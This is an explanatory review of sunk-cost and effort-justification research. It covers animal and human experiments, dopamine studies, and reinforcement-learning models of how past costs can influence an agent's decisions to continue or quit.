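In *Sunk Cost*, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe avoided this problem by setting the number of pecks a pigeon had to make before it could choose. The birds learned that a green key needed 30 pecks and a red key needed 10. On some trials they first had to peck the green key 10, 15 or 20 times. They then had to peck a white key in the middle before choosing whether to finish on green or switch to red. The middle key ensured that returning to green was no easier than moving to red.

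| Pecks already made on green | Pecks left on green | Pecks needed on red | Chose green, first group | Chose green, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 71% | 77% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 96% | 96% |

Each group had only four birds, and the preference after 10 pecks was not statistically significant in either group. After 15 pecks it was clearly significant, even though finishing on green took five more pecks than switching. With no prior pecks, all the birds preferred red. Zentall later took this as a sign that pigeons place added value on completing a task.

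A third group of four pigeons also pecked green up to 20 times before choosing, but the number of pecks left on green then varied randomly among 10, 15, 20 and 30. These pigeons strongly preferred red however much they had already pecked. If pigeons just disliked leaving a key they had worked on, or wasting the work, this group should have stayed with green too.

The groups differed in whether past pecks predicted the work ahead. For the first two groups, green needed 30 pecks if the birds had made none and 15 on average if they had made some. Having already pecked therefore meant that green would take less work on average, and the birds may have overreacted to this. If so, they used past work as evidence about the work ahead and misjudged it. This fits the uncertainty explanation only partly, because the birds had plenty of training and the work left on green followed a fixed rule. But they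 still had to keep count, because no light or color showed them how many pecks remained.

In *The sunk cost effect in pigeons and people*, White and Magalhães (2015) propose that the bias can be explained by within-trial contrast, in which a reward seems better after more work. This makes the third group's lack of bias puzzling, since those birds had worked just as hard before choosing.

Fujimaki and Sakagami came closer to holding the remaining work constant. Their four pigeons could choose a color that needed 2 pecks or one that needed more, and the larger number was set separately for each bird. On some trials, a bird first had to peck the higher-peck color 20 times, which did not reduce the number of pecks it would need afterward. A sunk-cost effect would make the bird choose that color more often after those 20 pecks than without them.

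The pigeons did this only in a condition that also included trials where initial pecks at the higher-effort color could bring food. Fujimaki and Sakagami, who call their test preliminary, conclude that such experience may cause the fallacy. The experience could also have taught the birds to expect food from that color after a run of pecks. To check this, an experimenter could give the birds the same experience and then many trials in which the first 20 pecks never brought food. If the birds still preferred the higher-effort color after pecking it, expecting food would be a much less likely explanation.

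## Do people value rewards more because they worked for them?

Psychologists linked effort and value in people decades before the experiments with starlings and pigeons. They explained the link with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict and change one to relieve the discomfort. Someone who suffers to join a club and then finds it dull can decide that the suffering wasn't so bad or that the club is better than it seemed. Worse suffering is harder to play down, so it should make her like the club more. Psychologists call this effort justification.

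In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills tested whether a harsh initiation makes people like a group more. They randomly assigned 63 college women who had signed up for discussions about the psychology of sex to three conditions. They used random assignment because a harsh initiation puts off people who aren't keen to join, so comparing members of existing harsh and easygoing clubs wouldn't test the idea. Before joining, some women had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read five milder words, such as "petting", and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group but was actually a recording about sexual behavior in animals, made as dull as possible.

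The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales. Their total scores averaged 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 after none. Only one woman refused to take the test, so dropout can't explain the result. But with 21 women in each group, the true difference in average score between the severe and mild initiations could plausibly be from 3 to 45 points.

Relief could also explain the higher ratings. After an embarrassing test, even a dull talk may be pleasant, much as within-trial contrast would predict for a pigeon. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tried to rule out such explanations in a replication, *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). Electric shocks increased liking for the group when they were a condition of joining it, but not when they were part of an unrelated experiment. Relief should have followed the shocks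 in both cases.

Other replications suggest that the effect depends on participants' sex and on whether they also receive a reward. In *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974), women liked the group members most after a severe initiation. Men did not, and they were least interested in continuing after a severe initiation. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do*, Kamau repeated the experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity depended on whether they were also rewarded for completing the task.

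### Boxes, origami and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, tested whether ordinary work also makes people value its results more. In three of their four experiments, participants stated the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much bought the item at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the item was worth to them. In the fourth experiment, which used Lego, pairs of participants bid against each other.

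| Item and number of people | What the bidder had done | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Storage box (52) | Assembled it | $0.78 |
| | Inspected a ready-made one | $0.48 |
| Origami frog or crane (106) | Folded it | $0.23 |
| | Saw one folded by another participant | $0.05 |
| | Saw one folded by an expert | $0.27 |
| Lego set (118) | Built it | $0.84 |
| | Built it and took it apart | $0.43 |
| | Received it already built | $0.32 |
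| Storage box (39) | Assembled it | $1.46 |
| | Stopped two steps before the end | $0.59 |

People who folded origami seemed to think others would value it too. In a follow-up, 14 students bid 19 cents on average for their own cranes and guessed that other students would bid 21 cents.

Norton and colleagues conclude that work increases value only if the person completes it. People who took their Lego sets apart did more work than those who left them built, but bid about half as much. But a set in pieces may be worth less to someone who wants it built, and a half-assembled box still needs finishing. The last experiment also had no group with a ready-made box, so it can't show whether unfinished work adds value.

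### Completion, competence and ownership

A person who assembles a box puts in effort, but she also finishes something, proves that she can do it, and may start to feel that the box is hers. Any of these could raise the amount she bids for it. If effort is the cause, more work should add more value even when the work fails. If competence is the cause, success should matter, and feeling good about herself for another reason might remove the effect. If ownership is the cause, the effect should depend on whether she owns the box.

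*Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) favors the explanation that people value what they build more because building it makes them feel competent. People who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, compared with $0.57 for people who received it already built, and their pride in the car statistically accounted for much of the difference. In another experiment, participants first wrote about a personal value, and then some of them built a storage box. Builders bid more for the box than non-builders ($0.72 versus $0.46) if they had written about a value they considered unimportant. They bid no more than non-builders if they had written about their most important value, a task psychologists use to make people feel secure about themselves. The difference between these two results only just reached statistical significance.

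Walasek, Rakow and Matthews, in *When does construction enhance product value*, compared people who assembled a product with people who watched someone else assemble it. Participants then learned whether they owned the product or would have to buy it. With science kits and wooden butterflies, assembly increased the product's value only for owners. In a third experiment, with Lego, assembly had no significant effect on price. Walasek and colleagues suggest that people who have to buy what they built may expect a discount for their work. But in Norton and colleagues' experiments, people who built boxes bid more for them even though they did not own them.

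*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) also supports an explanation based on a feeling of ownership. So does *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), which combines 45 studies. On average, making or customizing something increased how much people valued it by 0.57 standard deviations, or about 0.38 after correcting for weak results that researchers may not have published. The effect was larger in studies where the work did more to make people feel that the product was theirs. Only four of the studies measured how people felt about themselves, which is too few to rule out a feeling of competence as an explanation.

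An experimenter could isolate effort by having people assemble identical boxes, randomly varying the number of tedious steps, and then asking them to bid on the boxes they built. Since everyone would finish and nobody would own the box, neither finishing nor ownership could explain higher bids from people who had done more steps, though pride in a harder job might.

Mochon and colleagues suggest that the IKEA effect contributes to sunk-cost behavior, because managers who keep funding a failing project may overvalue what they have built. But failing projects are usually unfinished. If Norton and colleagues are right that work adds value only when it is complete, the IKEA effect poorly explains why managers refuse to abandon them.

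### Avoiding effort and valuing it

In 2018 Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola used the term "effort paradox" to describe how people usually avoid effort even though it can add value. Models of decision-making usually assume that effort only reduces an option's value. According to *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more*, these models assume that a person judges a goal's value and the effort it needs separately, then combines the two.

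As with the starlings, part of the paradox disappears once we distinguish effort still to come from effort already spent. Mochon and colleagues asked 51 people whether they would generally pay more for a product that came assembled or one they had to assemble, and 92 percent chose the assembled one. People who don't want to assemble a table can still value it more after they have done so.

This doesn't explain why people sometimes choose the harder of two tasks in advance. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easy task overall, but some sometimes chose the hard one, especially for a larger reward. How much the hard task slowed people down helped predict whether they chose it, so it may not have been much harder for some of them. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) found that effort increased value for some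 people and reduced it for others, while a third group's preferences shifted.

Another explanation is that effort itself can become rewarding when reward regularly follows it. Psychologists call this learned industriousness. *The pleasure of effort* describes early studies in which rats and children worked harder and persisted longer if experimenters had previously rewarded them for a hard task rather than an easy one.

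### Solving one problem and then another

Bogdanov and colleagues ran two experiments, one in the laboratory and one online, in which people solved arithmetic problems to advance projects that might pay out. Each project had a 40, 50 or 60 percent chance of success. The problems used four single-digit numbers, and the hard ones required more carrying and borrowing. A third of the projects ended after one problem. For the rest, participants saw the difficulty of a second problem and a new chance of success before deciding whether to continue. They expected to receive a dollar for each success among five randomly chosen projects. Their answers did not affect whether a project succeeded.

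The table shows how often a typical participant agreed to the next problem when the chance of success was 50 percent, calculated from the published regression results.

| Work already done on the project | Next problem easy, laboratory | Next problem hard, laboratory | Next problem easy, online | Next problem hard, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 63% | 75% | 48% |
| One easy problem | 96% | 89% | 96% | 86% |
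| One hard problem | 94% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

When the next problem was easy, the estimated willingness to continue was slightly lower after a hard first problem than after an easy one, which a sunk-cost bias doesn't predict.

The large increase after any prior work isn't a clean test of whether past effort matters, because the two choices also differ in how much work remains. Someone starting a project has at least one problem to solve and a two-in-three chance of being asked to solve another, while someone at the second stage has exactly one left. Suppose the chance of a payout is worth 40 cents to a participant, and solving each problem is as unpleasant to her as losing 30 cents. At the second stage, continuing is worth 40 − 30 = 10 cents. At the start, if the odds and difficulty are the same, finishing the project is worth 40 − (5/3 × 30) = −10 cents. So she could sensibly refuse a problem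 at the start that she would accept at the second stage, even if she doesn't care about past effort.

Comparing people who had solved a hard problem with those who had solved an easy one avoids this difficulty, since both have one problem left. But people only reached the second stage if they had accepted the first problem. Suppose each participant's willingness varies between projects but stays the same within one. Based on the top row of the online results, a participant would then accept any problem in 48 percent of projects, only easy ones in 27 percent and none in 25 percent. After accepting an easy problem, they would accept a hard one in 48/75 = 64 percent of cases, but after accepting a hard problem, they would always accept another hard one. They would always accept an easy second problem, whatever the first had been.

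Selection alone therefore predicts that the first problem's difficulty will matter only when the second is hard, which is the main pattern Bogdanov and colleagues found. Selection doesn't explain all their results, because participants online accepted a hard problem after an easy one 86 percent of the time instead of 64. Having less work left could explain the rest, as could a real sunk-cost effect. The regression accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for someone growing tired of arithmetic during an hour-long session.

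Time spent could explain the increase after any prior work, but it is less likely to explain the difference between hard and easy first problems, since the hard ones took only 70 milliseconds longer on average in the laboratory and 2 milliseconds longer online. These small differences also suggest that the hard problems weren't much harder. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that solving a hard problem may have made people more confident about the next one.

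An experimenter could remove both confounds by randomly assigning everyone a first problem that they couldn't refuse, then offering them a project with exactly one problem left. The first problem would have advanced that project for half the participants and a different project for the others. Everyone would have spent similar time and effort and had the same practice. If people were more willing to solve the last problem when their earlier work had gone into the project on offer, neither selection nor the amount of remaining work could explain the difference.

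### The earlier failures

Bogdanov's coauthor Ross Otto had already failed three times to replicate Marcus Cunha and Fabio Caldieraro's 2009 experiment on sticking with a chosen product. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that mental effort matters more when people decide whether to finish a project than when they decide whether to switch products, because someone who abandons a project gets nothing for the effort, while someone who switches products still gets a product.

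This is plausible, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of decision using the same mental work. Physical work can clearly affect utilization decisions, as it did in the starlings. The older experiments also used hypothetical purchases, and thinking about which product to buy may not feel like much of an investment.

### Which findings need self-justification?

Ants and starlings also prefer rewards that followed more work, and few people think ants justify their choices to themselves. Zentall points out that if other animals share such a bias, it may not depend on complex human social experience. So a person's preference for a reward that took more work isn't, by itself, evidence of self-justification. A learned association between the reward and the relief or improvement it brought could be enough to produce that preference.

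That explanation works best when the task is repeated many times. The starlings and pigeons learned over many trials, whereas the women in Aronson and Mills's experiment went through one initiation and heard one discussion. Simple contrast could still operate after a single experience, but it doesn't explain why Gerard and Mathewson's shocks increased liking only when they were a condition of joining, or why writing about an important value would remove the IKEA effect. These results suggest that what people think about their work matters, although the IKEA result fits a need to feel competent at least as well as a need to justify effort.

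Other findings are harder to attribute to self-justification. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after putting in effort even when stopping would waste nothing, and also when a partner had put in the effort. When the effort was a partner's, people had none of their own to justify, though they may have felt they owed the partner something. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that past effort made a reward more valuable when people earned it for themselves but not when they earned it for someone else. The authors interpret this difference as self-justification, but an animal that values rewards by how much they improve its own condition would show it too.

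A more distinctive prediction of dissonance theory is that people feel a greater need to justify something they chose to do than something they had to do. Barry Staw reported in 1976 that people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for this. Vaidis et al. (2024) tested the prediction with a classic experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Contrary to the prediction, those who felt free to refuse did not change their opinion more than the others. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, agree with critics that this failure doesn't disprove the theory.

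Nobody in those essay experiments was working for a reward, so a closer test would repeat the IKEA experiments but let some people choose whether to assemble a box and require others to do it. To avoid self-selection, the experimenter would encourage the first group so strongly that nearly everyone agreed, as Aronson and Mills did with their embarrassing test. If only the people who had chosen the work then bid more for the box, relief at finishing it would be a poor explanation.

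## Does reinforcement learning make value depend on past cost?

The standard learning rule in reinforcement learning doesn't make value depend on past cost, even though starlings and ants can come to prefer rewards they worked harder to get just by learning from reward. Values come to depend on past cost only if the learner or its training has some further feature, and any of several features is enough.

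### Why the basic rule ignores past costs

In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate V(*s*) of the total reward it can expect from each state onward. When it moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it updates the estimate for the state it has just left:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent expected.

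Suppose a waiting mouse starts with every value estimate at 0. A pellet is worth 12, each second of waiting carries a penalty of 1, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 1. The last second brings the penalty and the pellet, so the prediction error is 11 and the estimate for "one second left" rises to 5.5. On later trials it rises to 8.25, then to about 9.6, and settles at 11. The estimate for two seconds left settles at 10, and each additional second left lowers the settled estimate by 1, so the estimate for ten seconds left is 2. Penalties the mouse received before reaching a state affect the estimates for earlier states but never enter the update for that state.

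The result is the same if the mouse remembers past costs. It could keep one estimate for "10 seconds left after waiting 5" and another for "10 seconds left after waiting 15", but both would settle at 2 because the same costs and the same pellet follow. An agent's estimate stops changing on average once it equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, and neither depends on how the agent got there. The estimates settle this way if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, visits every state often enough, and gradually lowers its learning rate where chance affects the rewards.

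Before learning is complete, past cost can still seem to matter. The mouse rarely reaches "10 seconds left after waiting 15", because only long delays lead there. If its value estimates start at 10 instead of 0, and those for later states are already correct, one visit lowers the estimate to 6 and five visits lower it to 2.25. A mouse that has visited this state once, but has visited "10 seconds left" after a shorter wait five times, will be more reluctant to leave after the longer wait. If its estimates start too low, it will be more willing to leave. The difference fades with training in both cases.

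The result also requires costs to be additive, as they are for the waiting mouse. An animal's energy costs are not additive, because burning energy changes how much the animal benefits from its next meal.

### Leaving the animal's condition out of the memory

Suppose again that the benefit of energy reserves of *x* is √*x*. An animal with reserves of 9 does work that reduces them to 4, then eats a meal of 3 units. One cue comes on before the work and another after it, just before the meal. On other trials, with different cues, the animal gets the same meal without working.

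| | Reserves before and after the work | Reserves after eating | Benefit after the late cue | Benefit after the early cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 9, then 4 | 7 | √7 − √4 = 0.65 | √7 − √9 = −0.35 |
| No work | 9, then 9 | 12 | √12 − √9 = 0.46 | √12 − √9 = 0.46 |

The work brings a loss of √9 − √4 = 1. Temporal-difference learning passes information backward, from later states to earlier ones, so this loss lowers the value of the early cue but not that of the late cue. The late cue becomes more valuable because it follows work. As with the lights in the earlier example, the animal prefers the late cue that used to follow work but avoids the early cue that leads to it.

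The preference for the late cue disappears if the state includes the animal's reserves. The animal would then learn that either late cue is worth 0.65 when its reserves are 4 and 0.46 when they are 9, so it would have no reason to prefer one cue to the other at any given level of reserves. The preference arises because the animal stores a single value for each cue and leaves out the condition that made the meal so valuable, as the starlings seem to have done with hunger.

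### When time spent predicts what is left

An agent that can't see how much work remains may have to estimate it from the work it has done. Suppose a key worth 4 is in one of five boxes, and opening a box costs 1. The expected number of boxes still to open is 3 at the start, 2.5 after one empty box and 1.5 after three, so continuing is worth 1, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively. An agent offered a reward of 2.2 to stop searching should accept after one empty box and refuse after three.

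These values are correct, and a temporal-difference learner that counts the boxes will learn them. But suppose someone starts moving the key to a random one of the five boxes after each failed attempt. The agent now needs five more attempts on average no matter how many it has made, so continuing is always worth −1. Until it relearns the values, it will still leave after one empty box and stay after three. This behavior meets the definition of a sunk-cost effect, although the agent learned it when each empty box did make continuing more valuable.

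Past effort can affect an agent's choices only if the agent has some record of what it has done, such as a count or a neural network's memory. An agent that responds only to its current observation can't tell whether it has opened one empty box or three. Training on tasks where the remaining work is hidden encourages an agent to develop such a record.

### Values measured against a baseline

Some learners store how much better an option is than the average for its setting. Suppose an animal encounters two settings, and in each a light comes on just before food worth 10. In the first, the animal incurs a cost of 6 before the light appears, so its average net gain per trial is 4. In the second, the cost is 1 and the average net gain is 9. If the animal values each light as the food that follows minus the setting's average net gain, the first light is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the second is worth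 10 − 9 = 1.

The food cancels out, so each stored value equals the cost the animal incurred before the light came on. When both lights later appear together, the animal prefers the one that followed the higher cost. It would still prefer that light if the other now led to food worth 14, unless it had a chance to relearn. This is close to within-trial contrast, and it doesn't require a curve like the square root. It does require the baseline to include a cost that the light's value leaves out, because the cost would cancel if both included it.

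Baselines are also common in training artificial agents, where they are usually harmless. A policy-gradient method adjusts the numbers that determine an agent's policy, which we can call θ, in proportion to

(*G* − *b*(*s*)) ∇log π(*a*|*s*).

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, *G* is the total reward that follows, and *b*(*s*) is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward from that state. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The baseline's average contribution is −*b*(*s*) times

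Σ π(*a*|*s*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*) = Σ ∇π(*a*|*s*) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all the actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. For an agent that waits with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2, the slope of log π with respect to the probability of waiting is 1/0.8 = 1.25 when it waits and −1/0.2 = −5 when it leaves. The average is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.

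The same calculation applies to sunk costs. If a programmer mistakenly counts past costs in the return *G*, those costs lower the score of every action in that situation by the same amount. This makes learning noisier, but on average it doesn't push the agent toward staying or leaving.

The proof applies when the baseline is the same for every action available at that moment. It doesn't cover an animal that stores a value of 6 for one light and 1 for another and compares them, because the animal has subtracted a different baseline from each. An artificial agent could make the same mistake if it learned relative values in separate tasks and later used them to choose between the tasks.

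### When different states share an estimate

A neural network doesn't keep a separate estimate for each state. It computes them all from the same adjustable numbers, so it may credit the wrong feature of a situation. Suppose a simple learner estimates the value of waiting as a constant plus one number times the seconds waited and another times the seconds left. It trains only on 20-second delays, with a pellet worth 12 and a cost of 1 per second. Since the two times always add up to 20, the learner can fit its experience equally well by crediting time waited, by penalizing time left, or with a mixture. If all its numbers start at zero, temporal-difference learning brings it very close to

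V = 0.6 × (seconds waited) − 0.4 × (seconds left).

The learner's estimate is correct throughout a 20-second delay, rising from −8 at the start to 12 at the end. With 10 seconds left, as for the two mice, the correct value is 2 whatever the length of the delay. But after waiting 5 seconds of a 15-second delay, the learner estimates −1 and leaves, and after waiting 15 seconds of a 25-second delay, it estimates 5 and stays.

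Training on several different delays would fix the problem, because only the time left would then predict the value. The problem is therefore a poor explanation for sunk-cost behavior in the Restaurant Row mice, which had weeks of experience with delays from 1 to 30 seconds. It is a more plausible explanation for an agent whose training was less varied than the situations it later meets.

Researchers who model animals also have to decide which states to combine. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model with Choice Traces for a Progressive Ratio Schedule*, Ihara, Shikano and colleagues studied mice that pressed a lever for food. The first reward took 1 press, and later ones took 2, 4, 6, 9 and so on. They thought it unlikely that a mouse represents each press separately when the requirement can exceed 100, so their models gave a single value to each of three actions: pressing the working lever,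 pressing a lever that did nothing, and checking the food tray.

The model that best fit the mice's behavior included a "choice trace", which grows each time the animal takes an action and can make it more likely to repeat that action. If the trace starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the remaining distance toward 1 with every press, it reaches 0.67 after 5 presses and 0.96 after 15. An animal that tends to repeat its actions would then be more likely to keep pressing after 15 presses than after 5, even if the number of presses left and the value of pressing were the same. So past work can make an animal persist without changing how much it values the reward.

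### Dopamine after hard work

Midbrain dopamine neurons seem to signal something like the prediction error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains that they respond strongly to a reward that is better than predicted, don't respond to one that is fully predicted, and become less active after one that is worse than predicted. If past effort makes this signal larger, it could affect what an animal learns.

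Eshel and colleagues found that mice released more dopamine when they had to make more nose pokes or endure more foot shock to get a reward. According to Stanford, the researchers varied reward size separately, and larger rewards also increased dopamine release in the striatum, a region involved in movement and motivation.

More pokes also take longer. *Oxygen responses within the nucleus accumbens are associated with individual differences* notes that longer delays increase the dopamine response to reward, and that a rising work requirement may make rewards less predictable. Either could produce a larger signal even if effort itself had no effect. The foot-shock results help here because a stronger shock doesn't require more pokes, though it might make a mouse hesitate.

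Touponse and colleagues (2026), in *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior*, traced the rise in dopamine release with effort to acetylcholine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. They gave mice the same sugar reward for different numbers of pokes and tracked both chemicals with fluorescent sensors. After hard work, nearby neurons released more acetylcholine when the reward arrived. Eshel says in Weiler's *Will work for dopamine* that dopamine peaked about 400 milliseconds later. The researchers tried about a dozen drugs that each blocked a different receptor. Only the drug that blocked nicotinic receptors, through which acetylcholine acts on dopamine fibers, stopped dopamine release from rising with effort.

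The mice also worked for direct stimulation of their dopamine fibers. The same stimulation released more dopamine when a mouse had worked harder for it. This suggests that the increase arises where the fibers release dopamine and doesn't require the midbrain to compute a larger prediction error.

SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* reports that blocking the acetylcholine signal also made the mice less willing to work as the task grew more demanding, but left them just as willing to collect sugar that was easy to get. This supports Eshel's suggestion that the extra dopamine helps animals keep working where food is hard to get. The result doesn't show a sunk-cost effect, because a mouse that refuses to poke 50 times is refusing work it hasn't yet done.

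### Does more dopamine mean a higher value?

A larger prediction error changes an estimate more, but doesn't necessarily lead to a higher final value. Suppose a reward is worth 1, and effort increases either its worth or the prediction error by half. The table shows the estimate's final value in each case.

| What effort does | Reward always comes | Reward comes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
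| Multiplies all prediction errors by 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multiplies only positive errors by 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Makes the reward itself worth 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If effort multiplies every prediction error, the animal learns faster, but the average error still reaches zero at the same value. If effort multiplies only positive errors, the learned value is higher when the reward is uncertain, because each success raises the estimate more than usual while each failure lowers it by the usual amount.

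Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019), in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, tested how effort affects learning in two monkeys. The monkeys had to hold their gaze on a small square for at least 1.6 seconds on hard trials and 0.1 seconds on easy ones. One cue signaled the difficulty beforehand, and another signaled afterward whether the monkey would get water. The monkeys failed more of the hard trials, so the researchers cut short some of the easy ones to make success equally common in both.

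The results fit the cue-timing example well. When the early cue signaled a hard trial, the 70 dopamine neurons responded less to it and the monkeys reacted more slowly. When the late cue for water followed a hard trial, the neurons responded more and the monkeys reacted faster. But holding still uses almost no energy, so a loss of energy reserves can't explain this. If the same mechanism produced these results, the condition that affects the reward's worth must be broader, such as fatigue or discomfort.

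The monkeys' choices were weaker evidence, because only one of the monkeys preferred the water cue from hard trials to the one from easy trials. These test choices never led to water, so the monkeys may have had little reason to choose carefully.

In another task, the monkeys had to learn in each session which of two new cues led to water. They learned faster on hard trials but ended up equally accurate on hard and easy trials. We would expect this if effort multiplied prediction errors without changing the final value. But equal accuracy doesn't rule out a change in value, because a monkey that has learned which cue brings water will choose it whether the water is worth 1 or 1.5.

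Tanaka and colleagues also considered whether relief at the end of the effort was itself rewarding. They argue against this because dopamine neurons responded equally to the late cues after hard and easy trials when those cues did not predict whether water would come. But the monkey already knew from the early cue how long the effort would last. If the neurons signal prediction errors, relief that the monkey fully expected should not have produced a response.

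Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, had 42 adults choose repeatedly between two pictures whose chances of giving a reward changed over time. Choosing one picture took a light squeeze of a handgrip, and the other took at least 44 percent of the person's maximum force. Some participants had taken a placebo and others sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor.

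In the placebo group, people learned more from wins and less from losses after squeezing harder. With parameters typical of that group and a picture that is rewarded half the time, the published equations imply that a hard squeeze raises the picture's learned value from about 0.50 to 0.53. But the dislike of squeezing hard lowers the picture's appeal by about 0.09, more than cancelling the gain. Accordingly, people were slightly less likely to repeat a hard choice after a win and slightly more likely to abandon it after a loss.

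In the sulpiride group, the best-fitting model had no effect of effort on learning. That suggests dopamine links effort and learning, but finding that different models best fit two small groups is weaker evidence than directly comparing how much effort affected learning in each. Jarvis and colleagues had also planned to test everyone with both the drug and the placebo, but they used only the first session because people changed their strategies in the second.

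Extra dopamine may also affect an animal's willingness to act without changing what it learns. *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats* cites experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons at the moment of reward made rats seek rewards more and made them less sensitive to rising work requirements. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine’s Role* describes a rat experiment in which dopamine's role depended on the timing of acetylcholine. Dopamine that followed a dip in acetylcholine predicted later changes in behavior, as a learning signal should, while dopamine that coincided with a burst of acetylcholine predicted how vigorously the rat moved.

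In Touponse and colleagues' mice, a burst of acetylcholine followed hard work, so on this account the extra dopamine might invigorate the animal more than it helps the animal learn. But the rat recordings came from a different part of the striatum, and the evidence about timing is conflicting. *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors* (Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues, 2024) found that pauses in the firing of acetylcholine neurons did not coincide with dopamine prediction errors. In the lower striatum, these neurons fired more when the prediction error was larger. *A cholinergic hub in the nucleus accumbens gates opioid-reward learning* (Yousefzadeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that acetylcholine in that region affects learning, at least about opioids.

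Researchers could test whether the extra dopamine raises learned value by using a drug to block the acetylcholine signal only while mice learn that one cue follows hard work and another follows easy work. Once the drug wore off, they would offer both cues with no work required. If untreated mice preferred the cue that had followed hard work and treated mice did not, the signal must have affected learning, because it would be working normally in both groups during the test.

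### A planner with a penalty for quitting

Kleinberg and colleagues' biased agent incurs a penalty for quitting equal to λ times what it has already spent on this occasion. The penalty makes it more reluctant to quit as it spends more, but doesn't distort its estimate of the reward. If it is offered two colored keys before it has spent anything, it has no reason to prefer the one that used to follow more work. An agent that stores one value for each cue prefers that key, but ignores what it has just spent.

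The penalty can also make losses grow. Suppose λ is one half and the agent has spent 8 on a project that can no longer succeed. Quitting feels like a loss of 4. If the next step costs 4, the agent will take it, because it wrongly expects to quit without a penalty afterward. It has then spent 12, so quitting feels like a loss of 6, and it will take another useless step that costs 6. The two steps after that can cost 9 and 13.5. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an agent that always expects to take just one more step.

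An agent that foresees its bias avoids this trap. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it loses at most λ/(1 + λ) of the final reward compared with an unbiased agent, or a quarter if λ is one third. But planning is much harder for it than for an unbiased agent, which can work backward from the goal because its best choice at each point doesn't depend on the route it took there. The agent that foresees its bias has to consider how much it will have spent by each route. They show that finding its best plan is at least as hard as counting all the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

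A reinforcement learner could acquire the same penalty if its training reduced its reward for quitting in proportion to the resources it had already used, and if it could observe or remember that amount. Its reluctance to quit would then be a correct response to its rewards, even if its designers had not intended it. Without such a reduction, an agent that fails to quit may have learned a distorted value or a habit of continuing. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) applies the term "sunk cost fallacy" to agents trained with neural networks, but the term doesn't by itself identify the cause.

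## Do trained agents and language models show sunk-cost effects?

Developers often train agents with a small penalty for every action (a step cost) or unit of computation (a compute cost), so that the agents finish quickly and use little computation. Such an agent is much like a mouse waiting for a pellet. If every step carries the same penalty and the agent can see how many steps remain, a well-trained agent should give no weight to the steps it has already taken when deciding whether to continue. Real training often doesn't meet these conditions, and past steps can then count for or against continuing.

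### What training under costs should teach

An agent that can't see how much work remains should treat the steps it has taken as evidence, but what those steps indicate depends on the tasks it was trained on. If those tasks resemble searching five boxes for a key hidden in one of them, the agent should be less willing to quit the longer it has worked.

Suppose instead that half the tasks are impossible, and that each step on a possible task has a one-in-ten chance of finishing it. The chance that the task is possible falls to 37 percent after 5 failed steps and 17 percent after 15. If the agent receives a reward of 50 for finishing and loses 1 for each step, one more step raises its expected total reward by about 0.9 after 5 failed steps but lowers it by about 0.1 after 15. The agent should give up after 14 failed steps.

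The form of the penalty matters too, even when the agent knows that exactly 10 steps remain.

| How training charges for steps | Cost of 10 more steps after 5 | Cost of 10 more steps after 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step | 10 | 10 |
| The square of the total number of steps | 200 | 400 |
| A single charge of 10 for going over 12 steps | 10 | 0 |
| A hard limit of 20 steps | The agent can finish | The agent can't finish |

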